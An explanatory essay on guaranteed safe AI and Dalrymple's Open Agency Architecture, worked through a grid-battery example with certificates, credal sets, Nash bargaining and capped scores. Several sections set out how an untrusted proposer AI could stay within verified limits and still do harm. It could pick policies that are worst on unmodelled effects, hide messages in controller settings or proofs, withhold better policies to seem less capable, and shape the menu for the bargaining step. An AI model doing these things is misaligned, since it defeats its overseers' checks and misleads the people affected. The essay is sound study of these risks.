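# Guaranteed safe AI and the choices left to the AI that proposes the plans

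## What a safety proof leaves undecided

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research programmes that aim to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. The AI searches for a plan, and people use it only if a small program they do trust has checked a proof that the plan keeps the risk of harm below an agreed limit. The approach is based on safety engineering, where the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to show that a failure is sufficiently unlikely before anyone may operate them. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead, trying many inputs and looking for bad behaviour. Testing can find faults, but it gives only weak evidence that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of evaluation before its release. Users got round its safeguards within a day.

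Between 2020 and 2023 several researchers, including Christian Szegedy, Sanjit Seshia, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, published agendas of this kind. David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", posted his, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022. At the Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023, Russell, Tegmark, Dalrymple and the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio noticed how much their agendas had in common, and with thirteen co-authors they described the whole family of approaches in the May 2024 paper. By then Dalrymple was directing a programme on it, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

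### The parts of the scheme

A large battery on an electricity grid is a convenient and realistic example. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind ARIA's programme, Dalrymple (2024) lists real-time power dispatch among the possible applications and notes that energy storage makes it especially complex.

The proposer is the powerful, untrusted AI that searches for a policy. A policy is a rule or trained controller that decides what to do in each situation. For the battery, it decides when to charge, when to feed power back and how much to keep in reserve.

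To predict a policy's effects, people need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Given the current state of the grid and an action by the battery, the world model returns the probabilities of what happens next, such as a change in demand, a drop in wind or a line failure. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For the battery, it requires the probability of a blackout in any year to be at most 1 in 10,000. One of Dalrymple's examples is subtler. It limits the probability that an AI controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing.

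The proposer then has to supply a certificate, which is evidence, checkable by a small trusted program, that the policy meets the specification relative to the world model. Barrier certificates, one of the kinds that Dalrymple lists, show how a short piece of evidence can settle a question about a whole year of operation. In its simplest probabilistic form a barrier certificate is a function that attaches a number, never below zero, to every state the grid could be in. The checker tests three conditions:

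- In the starting state the number is at most 0.0001.
- In every blackout state the number is at least 1.
- From any other state, if the battery follows the policy, the average value of the number one step later is no higher than its value now.

A nonnegative quantity that starts at 0.0001 and never rises on average can reach 1 with a probability of at most 0.0001, because a higher probability would by itself push the average above the starting value. So a policy that comes with such a function meets the limit, and nobody has to simulate the year or understand how the proposer found the function.

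The scheme depends on this difference in effort between finding and checking. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code written by people. The proposer can therefore be completely opaque. They also accept weaker evidence than a full proof, such as an estimate of the probability of harm with a known margin of error, though the strongest guarantees on their scale are sound upper bounds of the kind the battery needs.

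### A guarantee about a model of the world

ARIA describes a certificate as an argument that "a controller composed with a world model" satisfies its specification. The proof is therefore about the modelled grid, which may differ from the real one. If the world model omits ice storms, a policy can have a valid certificate and still fail in the first ice storm. Some properties hold whatever the world is like and can be proved without a world model, but a limit on blackouts is not one of them.

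Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step an hour, the battery's policy takes 8,760 steps a year. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each hour, the chance that it goes wrong at some point in the year is nearly 0.9%, about 87 times the blackout limit of 1 in 10,000. A model failure need not cause a blackout, but the proof no longer rules one out. To bring the yearly chance of a model failure below the blackout limit, the hourly error rate would have to fall to roughly one in 88 million.

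Engineers can narrow the gap by monitoring the grid while the policy runs for readings that do not fit the world model, and by keeping a simpler backup controller ready to take over if they appear. People can also audit the world model beforehand. Dalrymple considers this indispensable because the certification rests on the model, and he wants modelling languages that human experts can read. Ammann, writing as the programme's new director in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis (May 2026), observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

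Some critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of something as tangled as the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. A model can carry its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is thin. Every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. And an AI that could carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. I would lean on the first two

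 more than on the third, since an AI's ability to predict the world does not put a readable model into an auditor's hands.

### Credal sets and the certified set

Giving each event a single probability often implies more knowledge than anyone has. Decades of records may support a precise figure for how often a transformer fails, but no record fixes the probability that a saboteur attacks the control network next winter. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that people use together when they cannot trust any single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member holds one full set of probabilities and the committee as a whole represents what the person believes. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held, in a passage that the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes, that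 declining to name a number can be a clear and cool judgement that the evidence would make any number arbitrary. Dalrymple adds a mathematical reason for using credal sets. Some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, so even "treat every case as equally likely" has no meaning there. A guarantee over a credal set must hold for every distribution in it, so it can be no stronger than the most pessimistic distribution allows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in much the same way, with a model that allows a range of behaviours for each person and a verifier that has to validate the specification for all of them.

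With this in hand, the policies that a proof can let through form a definite set. Write Π for all possible policies, M for the credal set of world models and p for the highest acceptable probability of harm. The certified set is

C = { π ∈ Π : P(harm | π, m) ≤ p for every m ∈ M }

or, in words, every policy whose probability of harm is at most p under every model in the credal set. Strictly, the certified set contains only the policies for which a valid certificate exists, and a few policies may satisfy the formula although no one could ever prove it. That gap makes no difference to the problem of choosing among policies that pass.

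Adding a model to M can only remove policies from C, and raising p can only add them. The formula doesn't rank the policies within C. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to work this way, so that a policy can satisfy one completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise any further. But when two policies both satisfy the specification completely, it gives no reason to prefer either.

A safety proof usually leaves a great many policies tied. If a battery policy passes with room to spare, so will a variant that starts charging a minute later and another that keeps slightly more charge in reserve.

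### Four policies for a battery

Suppose the proposer has found four battery policies and a valid certificate for each. The operator also has a cost target for the year, which is not part of the safety specification. The blackout probabilities below are worst cases over the credal set.

| Policy | Yearly blackout probability | Share of the permitted risk | Chance of meeting the cost target |
|---|---|---|---|
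| A | 0.9 in 10,000 | 90% | 99.5% |
| B | 1 in a million | 1% | 98.2% |
| C | 5 in 100,000 | 50% | 98.0% |
| D | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 60% |

All four pass, so the proof gives no basis for choosing between them. On these figures, a person who saw the whole table would quickly rule out C and D, because B is safer than both and more likely to meet the cost target, slightly more than C and much more than D. Reasonable people could differ over A and B, since A is 1.3 percentage points more likely to meet the target but has 90 times the blackout risk.

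But nobody has to see the table. The proposer may submit just one policy with its certificate, and if that policy is D, the checker will accept it. The residual choice is the proposer's freedom to choose which policy in the certified set to submit.

A tighter limit would still leave the AI a choice. A limit of 1 in 50,000 would exclude A and C but leave D, the policy that most often misses its cost target. Of these four, only B would meet a limit of 1 in a million, but a real certified set would still contain many policies nearly identical to B.

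### What a proposer could do with the choice

Guaranteed safe AI does not assess the motives of the AI that proposes a policy. Dalrymple and colleagues say that it does not matter how developers produced the AI, or whether anyone can interpret it, so long as the verifier and the world model establish that its output meets the specification. This is right for the specified harm. But the checker's verdict covers only the one policy and certificate it receives, so a proposer that is hostile, or merely indifferent to what people want, can do damage in ways that don't affect the verdict.

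A hostile proposer could pick the policy that is worst on something the specification omits. The battery's specification covers blackouts but not air pollution. Suppose policy C stays within the blackout limit by running an old diesel plant beside a housing estate every winter evening. C would pass, because the checker tests only the stated limit. An indifferent proposer might choose C by accident, since its search didn't penalize fumes. A hostile one could search the certified set for the policy with the most fumes, and the larger the set, the worse its worst member is likely to be. The world model may not help either, because Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that it cover the effects relevant to the specification. A model built for blackouts may have no variable for air quality, so an operator who thought of the fumes could not use it to check them.

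Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related problem, Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A measure of harm may track real harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it when a strong optimiser targets it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to be reliable with a capable AI. The diesel plant shows that trouble can arise even when the specification is accurate about what it covers. One in 10,000 is the true worst-case bound on blackouts, but the plan causes damage that this bound doesn't cover.

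The proposer could also use its choice of policy to send information. If it has agreed on a code with somebody who can see which policy the operator runs, its choice among A, B, C and D can send one of four messages, or two bits. A trained controller may contain 10,000 numerical settings, and if the proof has enough slack, the proposer could nudge the last digit of each up or down without breaking the bound. That gives 10,000 bits, or around 200 words of plain text. The recipient might be another AI system, a human accomplice, or an engineer who studies the design. The certificate could also carry a message, since one theorem can have many valid proofs and the checker accepts any of them. Detecting messages would require a description of what one looks like, and the trusted checker only tests whether each step of an argument is valid.

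Finally, the proposer could hold back a better policy. It might find B but submit C, or submit nothing and report that its search failed. An AI might do this to appear less capable than it is, or to make people loosen the limit so that it can offer a policy it prefers. The certificate for C proves that C meets the limit, but it gives no evidence that no policy in the certified set is better than C, which is much harder to establish.

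More proof could reduce withholding more directly than it could reduce the other dangers. Mathematicians can certify that a solution is the best available for some well-structured problems. Branch-and-bound certificates, which Dalrymple includes in his list, can do this for certain optimisation problems with whole-number variables. An operator could likewise require a proof that no certified policy has a better chance of meeting the cost target. Such a proof is harder to find, and may be out of reach for a neural controller on a real grid. Requiring it would also make the proposer pursue the cost target as hard as it can. In the battery case, the proposer would have to choose A, the policy closest to the blackout limit, and the requirement would do nothing about diesel fumes.

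Another approach is to complete the specification. In their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale whose top level "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". The proposer could not exploit omissions in such a specification, though it could still signal through its choice between equally good policies. Nobody has such a specification, and much of the appeal of guaranteed safe AI is that narrow tasks don't need one. The early proposals therefore left the specification incomplete and addressed the choice of policy. In 2022 and 2023, Dalrymple and others considered letting people select among certified policies with the help of a bargaining rule, and capping the performance score so that the AI gains nothing by optimising past a set level.

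## 2022 to 2023: people and a bargaining rule choose among certified policies

Dalrymple's first answer was to give people much of the choice. In the Open Agency Architecture, the plan he posted as davidad in December 2022, the AI trains a range of policies, a solver looks for a compromise between the people the decision affects, and those people vote on the result. Dalrymple wanted an AI system that could end the period in which badly built AI might cause a catastrophe, and he thought its top-level policy might run for decades. The steps are easier to follow in the much smaller case of the grid battery.

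### From preferences to a vote

The process starts with the stakeholders, meaning everyone with a recognised say. AI services that Dalrymple calls elicitors help them write their preferences in the formal language of the world model. Other elicitors search for courses of events that satisfy every recorded preference but that people would still hate. One of these elicitors might come up with policy C's diesel plant, and residents of the estate beside it could then record a preference about air quality.

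Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, described a simpler way to collect preferences in their May 2023 roadmap for a prototype. The system asks each participant which features of the decision they care about and suggests a measure for each, such as the Gini coefficient (a standard index of inequality) for fairness. All the features start with equal weight. The participant then adjusts the weights with sliders and sees how the ranking of the options changes.

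Suppose the battery has two stakeholders, consumers and the electricity supplier, whose preferences give the four policies the invented scores below. A score of 0 means no better than the current grid. Consumers like the low bills under A, which reduce the supplier's margin. The supplier earns most from C, which runs the diesel plant it owns.

| Policy | Utility to consumers | Utility to supplier |
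|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The AI then uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to train policies inside the world model for many weightings of the stakeholders' preferences. If consumers get weight w and the supplier gets 1 − w, A has the highest combined score when w is above 0.75, B when w is between about 0.43 and 0.75, and C when w is lower. No weighting favours D, so training that works as intended would produce A, B and C.

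Next, a bargaining solver calculates each policy's value to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal bargain, meaning that no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. The bargain may be a lottery, such as running A with one probability and C with another. Dalrymple wants the random numbers for the draw to come from a verifiable source such as drand, a service in which independent organisations jointly publish a new random number at regular intervals. Anyone can check the numbers afterwards, and neither the proposer nor any single organisation can manipulate them.

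Finally, the stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, and they decide together whether to deploy it. Dalrymple suggests a weighted majority vote, or any other procedure that a weighted majority prefers to such a vote. The comparison matters because the best compromise among bad options can still be worse than deploying none of them.

### The bargaining rule

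There are usually many Pareto-optimal bargains, and the December post gives no rule for choosing one. By May 2023 Dalrymple had written code that implemented a rule for two parties, which Turan and colleagues describe. In August he adopted the same rule for the whole plan in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, arguing that a proposal on this scale has to come as close as possible to a fair improvement for every citizen. He also chose it because engineers and governments would need to work together without hiding their goals.

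The rule is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. It needs a baseline, which is the utility that each party can expect if they fail to agree. Write u₁ and u₂ for the two parties' utilities under a possible deal, and d₁ and d₂ for their baselines. The solution is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among all deals that leave neither party below its baseline. Because the gains are multiplied, a deal that gives one party no gain at all scores zero, however well the other does. Nor does it help to exaggerate one's scale. If the supplier reported all its utilities at ten times their size, every product would grow tenfold and the ranking would stay the same.

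For the baseline, Dalrymple chose the "random dictator". Each party's baseline is the average result it would get if a stakeholder picked at random could impose their favourite policy. The consumers would choose A and the supplier would choose C, so the consumers' baseline is (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and the supplier's is (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5.

A leaves the supplier below 4.5, C leaves the consumers below 7, and D leaves both parties short. B gives the consumers a gain of 1 and the supplier a gain of 1.5, so the product of the gains is 1.5. The solver also has to consider lotteries, because four policies alone offer no smooth range of compromises. Turan and colleagues propose doing this in two stages, first listing the Pareto-optimal options (or a representative sample of them) and then finding the best probabilities to attach to each. Here no lottery beats B. For example, running B with a probability of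 90% and A otherwise gives gains of 1.2 and 0.9, whose product is only 1.08.

### Leaving an option off the menu

The solver can bargain only over the policies it has received. Suppose the proposer found B but withheld it. The baseline stays at (7, 4.5), because B was neither party's favourite. Each percentage point of probability moved from C to A gives the consumers 0.06 and takes 0.09 from the supplier, and putting any probability on D only makes matters worse. No remaining policy or lottery improves on the baseline for both parties, so they end up with the baseline, a coin toss between A and C. Neither knows that B would have given the consumers 1 more and the supplier 1.5 more.

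A proposer that wanted the diesel plant to run could do better still by choosing its omissions carefully.

| Policies on the menu | Baseline (consumers, supplier) | Result | Chance that C runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | (7, 4.5) | B | 0% |
| A, C, D | (7, 4.5) | Coin toss between A and C | 50% |
| B, C, D | (6, 7.5) | Coin toss between B and C | 50% |
| C, D | (4, 9) | C | 100% |

In the third row, removing A changes the outcome even though A would not have been chosen. This happens because A was the consumers' favourite and helped to set their baseline. In Nash's theory, removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference as long as the baseline stays fixed. Here the baseline depends on which options are available, so that result does not apply.

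In every row, each policy has a valid certificate, the solver computes the right answer and the random draw is not rigged. The final review would not catch the omission either, because reviewers compare the bargain with the status quo. Both parties would have reason to approve C, since it leaves them better off than the current grid does. Whoever writes the menu therefore still controls much of the choice, even when other people make the final decision.

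The problem depends on how people define the options. One of Turan and colleagues' examples is participatory budgeting, in which residents divide public money between projects. There a formula defines the options as every allocation that stays within the budget, and no one can leave any out. A formula also defines the certified set, but nobody can list its members. People learn that a particular controller exists only when a search finds it, and the proposer runs that search.

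### Several proposers instead of one

An obvious remedy is to stop relying on a single proposer. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), trace the name of Dalrymple's architecture, and many of its high-level ideas, to Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues for a system that works more like an organisation than like one opaque AI that plans and acts on its own goals. Several generative models respond to a request with different plans, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people select one, and separate agents carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Other systems monitor the work so that people can revise the plan.

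Drexler's scheme relies on plans that the generators have to write out for others to use, with no solver or formal proof. He counts a poor explanation as a good reason to reject a plan. The roles are split up, but any of them could go to a very capable system.

Using several independent generators makes it less likely that an option is missing. If each of five has an even chance of leaving B out, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 32. But generators with the same training data may overlook the same policies, and generators with the same goal may all suppress the same one. Dalrymple is convinced by Drexler's arguments that people can make collusion very unlikely, though he thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble. With only two AI systems set against each other, he expects the probability of collusion to approach certainty as they become superintelligent.

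A commenter on Drexler's post pointed out a problem that would remain even if the generators were honest. If people could read four billion proposals, choosing one would convey only 32 bits, or 4 bytes, about what they want. A plan for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes, so the generators would still settle nearly everything in it. A committee that reads ten proposals supplies just over three bits. The commenter would have people compare two proposals at a time while the generator revises its work after each verdict, so that four billion proposals would yield two billion bits. The choice between B and C matters a great deal to the people on the estate, however few bits it conveys. But choosing from a finished list still conveys little about what people want, and feedback during the search would let them influence what reaches the list.

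### Fanatics and the baseline

The random dictator baseline has a weakness even with a complete menu, because it depends on what each stakeholder would do with complete power, including things no one would agree to.

Suppose there is a fifth certified policy, E, which cuts the consumers' bills a little further by ruining the supplier, with utilities (11, −9). E becomes the consumers' favourite, and the baseline becomes (7.5, 0). Although nobody runs E, its presence changes the best deal from B to a lottery that runs B with a probability of 62.5% and A otherwise. The lottery is worth 8.75 to the consumers and only 3.75 to the supplier, which is more than a third less than the supplier got from B.

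The effect could be terrible if the bargain included all of humanity. A commenter on the August list imagines a few fanatics who think that heretics deserve eternal torture and that nearly everyone else is a heretic. If the draw picked a fanatic, a powerful AI would hurt people as badly as it could. If one person in a million is such a fanatic, and the AI could inflict harm worth minus a billion to each victim on a scale where B is worth 8 to the consumers, the chance of drawing a fanatic lowers each victim's baseline by 1,000. The victims would accept very bad terms to avoid the draw, and the fanatics would dominate the bargain.

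The objection came from work on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In one version, delegates bargain on people's behalf with a random dictator baseline. Cederborg complains in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that this version gives a lot of extra influence to anyone who values hurting others for its own sake, and that this went unnoticed for years. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* thinks even five people and two goods could be enough for a bad outcome if one of the five is a sadist.

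Dalrymple replied that the random dictator can only choose among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence, meaning outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be in that world. The dictator could not choose to hurt heretics, because that would make the heretics worse off. The same restriction fixes the battery example. The consumers could not choose E as dictators, because it would leave the supplier worse off than it is now. The baseline returns to (7, 4.5), and B wins again.

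The commenter accepted that this was an important difference but answered that there might be no Pareto improvements. For example, two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, might define heresy so differently that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Both consider any AI that leaves heretics unpunished worse than no AI, whatever they get in return. Any outcome that improves anybody's life is then worse than no AI in the view of Gregg or Jeff. Two such people among billions would be enough to rule out every Pareto improvement.

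The argument depends on there being people whom no compensation could move, and it is hard to know how many there are. Less extreme fanatics cause a different problem. If Bob will agree only when heretics suffer, and Dave, an altruist, cares only about people's average quality of life, the deals they both prefer to the status quo are ones that improve most lives and make the heretics suffer. If no policy is acceptable to everyone, the grid in the battery example just stays as it is, but when a plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe, a veto by two people would defeat its purpose. The organisers would be tempted to exclude Gregg and Jeff, and if they can do that, they can take away anyone's veto.

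Another possibility is to change the baseline, the fallback strategy each party commits to in case talks fail. Standard bargaining theory rewards parties for threatening nasty fallbacks. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor looks for kinder ones that make threats less rewarding, but presents them only as promising options and leaves the question open. The commenter under Dalrymple's list would instead give all individuals a say over which preferences about themselves the AI adopts, so Gregg's wishes about a stranger wouldn't count without the stranger's consent. The commenter considers this necessary for safety but far from a complete proposal.

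### A political bargain in place of alignment

Kolly and Segerie criticise Dalrymple's plan for replacing "outer alignment", the task of giving an AI the right goal, with a political bargain. They ask who the stakeholders would be, suggesting candidates such as countries, religions, companies and future generations. They also ask who would represent them, how much weight each would carry, and how anyone would measure their gains and losses. They expect most participants to put humanity's survival first, but are unsure whether the approach as a whole would be robust.

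The solver can't answer these questions, but its result depends on them. For example, the mathematics gives no reason to prefer equal tickets in the random draw to two for the consumers and one for the supplier, on the grounds that there are more consumers. With the two-to-one split, the baseline moves to (8, 3), and the best deal becomes a lottery that runs B three times in four and A otherwise. The supplier's expected utility falls from 6 to 4.5.

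Dalrymple conceded the point in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post. He wrote that his approach requires "saying something substantive" about who gets a lot of bargaining power, and he suggested citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. He saw the bargain as a way to recruit a coalition. Governments and companies racing to build powerful AI might prefer a joint project if they expected to do better in it than in the race. This depends on them believing that even the winner runs a real risk of catastrophe. He also planned to give policies a time limit, so that stakeholders could change course when one expired.

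*Gaia Network*, a post from December 2023, goes further, claiming that only plans that turn outer alignment into negotiation and model-based decision-making have a chance of being feasible. Dalrymple was less sweeping. Asked whether his architecture avoids the central problem, he said he wouldn't object to that charge if the problem is building an AI that humanity would be happy to defer to forever. He expected more ambitious work on human values to be necessary in the long run, and described his plan as a compromise forced by short timelines.

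The dispute is hard to judge without a working example, because it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty is political and how much lies in getting usable preferences from people. Turan and colleagues hoped to try the method on funding decisions, participatory budgets and the design of safer electricity grids. About two years after the April 2023 post, one of its two authors reviewed the plan's progress, called the lack of prototypes concerning and knew of nothing publicly available.

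### Policies that nobody can read

All of this assumes that stakeholders can tell what they are voting on. Dalrymple does not expect people to understand the trained policies. He points out that the best policy for a game as simple to describe as Go can be far beyond human understanding.

His answer in the August list is that people should check the specification and the concepts it is written in, and leave the plan to formal verification. Scientific principles and requirements are generally much simpler than engineering blueprints. A resident can understand "at most one blackout in 10,000 years" without knowing how the battery decides when to charge. When developers train an AI on people's reactions to its plans, they also reward plans that merely look good. Requiring the AI to satisfy a formal specification instead removes this incentive to deceive people.

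Another commenter, on the December post, doubted that people could manage even this, since they are poor at evaluating formal statements only a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple replied that good formal descriptions might turn out to be surprisingly short, and that large organisations already review code at scale. He said that at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines at Google. He would let AI assistants help but warned that reading their output cannot replace understanding the formal text. The analogy with code is limited, because reviewers can run a program and see it fail, whereas a missing clause in a safety specification may cause no visible problem until somebody exploits it.

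The answer is also stronger for safety than for selection, since every policy on the menu meets the specification. The solver compares the policies using the stakeholders' recorded preferences, which people can read and correct, but it can consider only what the world model represents. Suppose the consumers score C at 4 only because of the diesel fumes and would otherwise score it 9. If the world model has no variable for air quality, the solver will use 9. C then appears better than B for both parties, so the solver drops B and the bargain becomes a coin toss between A and C.

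Dalrymple would still have people judge consequences in one way, by watching simulations of a policy to spot safety properties that the specification left out. A resident who sees the diesel plant start up in a simulation could ask for a limit on fumes, and the search would restart with that limit added to the specification. This works only for harms that the simulation can show.

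## 2022 to 2023: limits on how hard the AI may optimise

People and bargaining rules can only select from the policies the AI proposes, so Dalrymple also tried to change which policies the search favours. A search that rewards every small gain in performance tends to produce extreme policies. If the reward stops rising once performance is good enough, and large side effects lower the score, the proposer gains less by looking for extreme policies.

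The worry came up early, in the comments under davidad's December 2022 post. One commenter restated part of the plan with a thought experiment in which an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, but not their molecules. People write a model of the world that runs from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and treat it as a credal set. They then state a theorem that, under every model in the set, a given policy very probably puts the strawberries on the plate and has no other large-scale effect. An untrusted AI searches for a policy and a proof.

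The commenter was explaining the idea without defending it. One difficulty was that anything able to find such a policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A capable search tries an enormous number of policies, so it will find any loophole in the theorem. The hope is that for every harmful policy, at least one model in the credal set represents the harm, so that the policy fails in the worst case. But the set can't be too pessimistic. If it included every freak movement of heat that physics allows, no policy would pass.

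The commenter thought that striking this balance was much of the work. If it can be struck for strawberries, there should be a much smaller example, ideally a toy problem where anyone can see that only policies with a new and milder kind of optimisation satisfy the theorem. The commenter wanted something different from satisficing, which accepts anything above a threshold and so lets through extreme policies along with modest ones. It also had to differ from meliorising, which keeps replacing the current option with a better one and so reaches extreme policies if it runs for long enough. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed that a toy example should be possible and said it was on his list of things to demonstrate.

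In the battery case, suppose the theorem requires only a 98% chance of meeting the cost target. A policy that seizes control of every power station in the region would pass. If the theorem also forbids other large-scale effects, this policy fails, provided that some model in the set represents who controls the power stations. This rules out one extreme policy, but the toy example would have to show that every remaining policy is mild, including the ones nobody thought of.

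### What the score may reward

Dalrymple set out his requirements in August 2023, in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, under the heading of instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same things, such as money, control and their own continued operation, because these help with almost any goal. He wanted to contain the AI's power and use it only for limited purposes, such as preventing a catastrophe or supplying clean water, rather than make the AI itself weaker.

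The performance measure should have a lowest and a highest possible value, or record only whether a catastrophe occurred. The list includes no argument for this, but without an upper limit, if the battery earned a point for every pound it saved, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion pounds would be worth as much as a certain million, and some riskier plan could always have a higher expected score. Without a lower limit, a tiny reduction in the chance of an unlimited loss could justify any expense.

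The measure should also apply to whole trajectories, the full course of events including the AI's own actions. Dalrymple writes that otherwise the ends may always justify the means. A score based only on the state of the grid on 31 December would be the same for a battery that kept the lights on all year and one that cut off a hospital in March.

These two conditions may not stop the AI from seeking power. Even if the outcome is a plain yes or no, the AI might try to make a yes as probable as possible, and in an uncertain world it can always raise that probability by gaining more power. A battery policy with a 99.5% chance of meeting its cost target could reach 99.6% by hoarding spare transformers, and a little more by gaining influence over the regulator. Dalrymple therefore wants a capped score, which stops rising once the probability of a yes reaches a reasonable level, such as 98%.

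The cap removes the incentive to take more control only above the set level. If the cap is 98% and the best modest policy has a 90% chance of success, a search can still raise the score by up to eight points by finding a policy that takes more control. So people have to know roughly what ordinary means can achieve before they choose the cap. A credal set makes this harder, because if the score uses the worst case over all the models, a pessimistic model can pull every modest policy below 98%, and the cap then has no effect on them.

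### The cap and the battery

Policy A has a 99.5% chance of meeting the cost target, B 98.2%, C 98.0% and D 60%. With a cap at 98%, A, B and C all score 0.98 and D scores 0.60.

The cap removes the reason to prefer A. It also widens the residual choice, because a proposer that has to submit a policy with the highest score can now pick any of the three, including C, which runs the diesel plant beside the housing estate. A well-meaning AI can safely stop at a policy that reaches the cap, but a hostile one can use the same freedom to choose C.

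Dalrymple narrows the choice again because, he notes, the easiest plan to find may involve an unacceptable degree of power-seeking and control over things unrelated to the task. He requires the score to fall as the policy's status quo divergence rises, which is how far the policy moves the world from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. For example, someone could measure each policy's divergence on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract a tenth of it from the capped score.

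| Policy | Capped score | Divergence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.950 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.975 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.968 |

B wins. D cannot catch up at this weight even if its divergence is zero.

The choice of weight matters, and nothing in the list fixes it. With the cap, B beats A at any positive weight. Without the cap, B still wins at a weight of 0.1, but A would win below 0.052 because its extra 1.3 percentage points would outweigh the penalty. Above 7.6, a version of D with zero divergence would beat B, so the score would favour a policy that changes nothing and usually misses its target. In the battery case, the range between 0.052 and 7.6 leaves plenty of workable weights. In a harder task, the useful policies might all have large side effects, and the choice of weight would decide whether the AI did anything at all.

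Ranking the two aims in strict order would remove the need for a weight. In a discussion of time-limited agents, Dalrymple suggested that an AI might first reach the best available score and then minimise something like its energy use among the policies that tie. With divergence in place of energy, the AI would compare A, B and C and choose B. But a strict order can also choose badly. Suppose the only candidates were A and a policy with a 97.9% chance of success and no side effects. The strict order would choose A despite its divergence of 0.30, because A reaches the cap and the other policy narrowly misses it. The weighted score would choose the other policy, by 0.979 to 0.950.

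Neither method helps with effects that the divergence measure leaves out. If 0.10 of C's divergence of 0.12 comes from diesel fumes, and the world model has no variable for air quality, then C's measured divergence is only 0.02 and its score rises to 0.978, above B's 0.975. This is worse than the earlier tie between A, B and C, when an indifferent proposer might have picked B, because now even a proposer that follows the score faithfully will submit C. The penalty pushes the search towards policies whose side effects are not measured.

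The penalty also does not stop the proposer from hiding a message in the last digits of a controller's settings, because those digits barely affect the divergence. This is one reason Dalrymple's list separately limits the complexity of plans.

### Uncertainty about people

The penalty on divergence applies whenever the world departs from the forecast, so it gives the AI a reason to force the world to follow the forecast. Dalrymple wanted to avoid this incentive.

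Suppose that without the AI, 5% of the households in a town would buy an electric car next year, and that the cheaper power from the battery would raise this to 8%. If the AI has a precise model of how people react to advertising, it can run a campaign against electric cars and bring the figure back to 5%, which improves its score. The campaign manipulates the whole town and does not help to store electricity.

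Dalrymple proposes fixing this by making the world model highly uncertain about human decisions. The uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that no single probability can express it. The credal set then contains many models of how people might respond, and the score uses the largest divergence that any of them predicts. With the cheaper power alone, for example, the share of buyers might be anywhere from 4% to 12%, so the largest divergence from the forecast is seven points. If the AI adds a campaign, the share might be anywhere from nothing to 30%, because in some models people react to advertising in extreme ways. The largest divergence is then 25 points. Dalrymple concludes that the most effective way to limit the divergence is not to interfere with people.

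The argument requires that, for each model of human behaviour, the score compares what people do with the AI against what the same people would do without it. If the AI leaves somebody alone, the two match in every model, however unpredictable the person is. If the score instead compared the outcome with one fixed forecast, people's unpredictability would count as divergence, and the AI would again gain by making them predictable.

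It also has a drawback in the example. The cheaper power affects people too, and in some of the models they respond strongly to it. The more uncertain the models are, the larger the penalty on any policy that affects people, including useful ones.

A commenter on the list proposed another way to remove the incentive. If people know which variables the AI should not control, they can calculate the score using the status quo values of those variables. The battery's score would assume that 5% of households buy electric cars, whatever happens. The AI would gain nothing by pushing the figure up or down, but it would also lose nothing if its policy happened to move the figure a long way.

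### The dispute over propaganda

The hardest test of these requirements is an AI that can persuade. One commenter on the August list considered a catastrophe in which AI-driven propaganda leaves people effectively insane. A specification that rules this out would have to define when an argument misleads its audience, which the commenter thought required a full account of either human values or good philosophical reasoning. Nothing in the list appeared to supply such an account or avoid the need for one.

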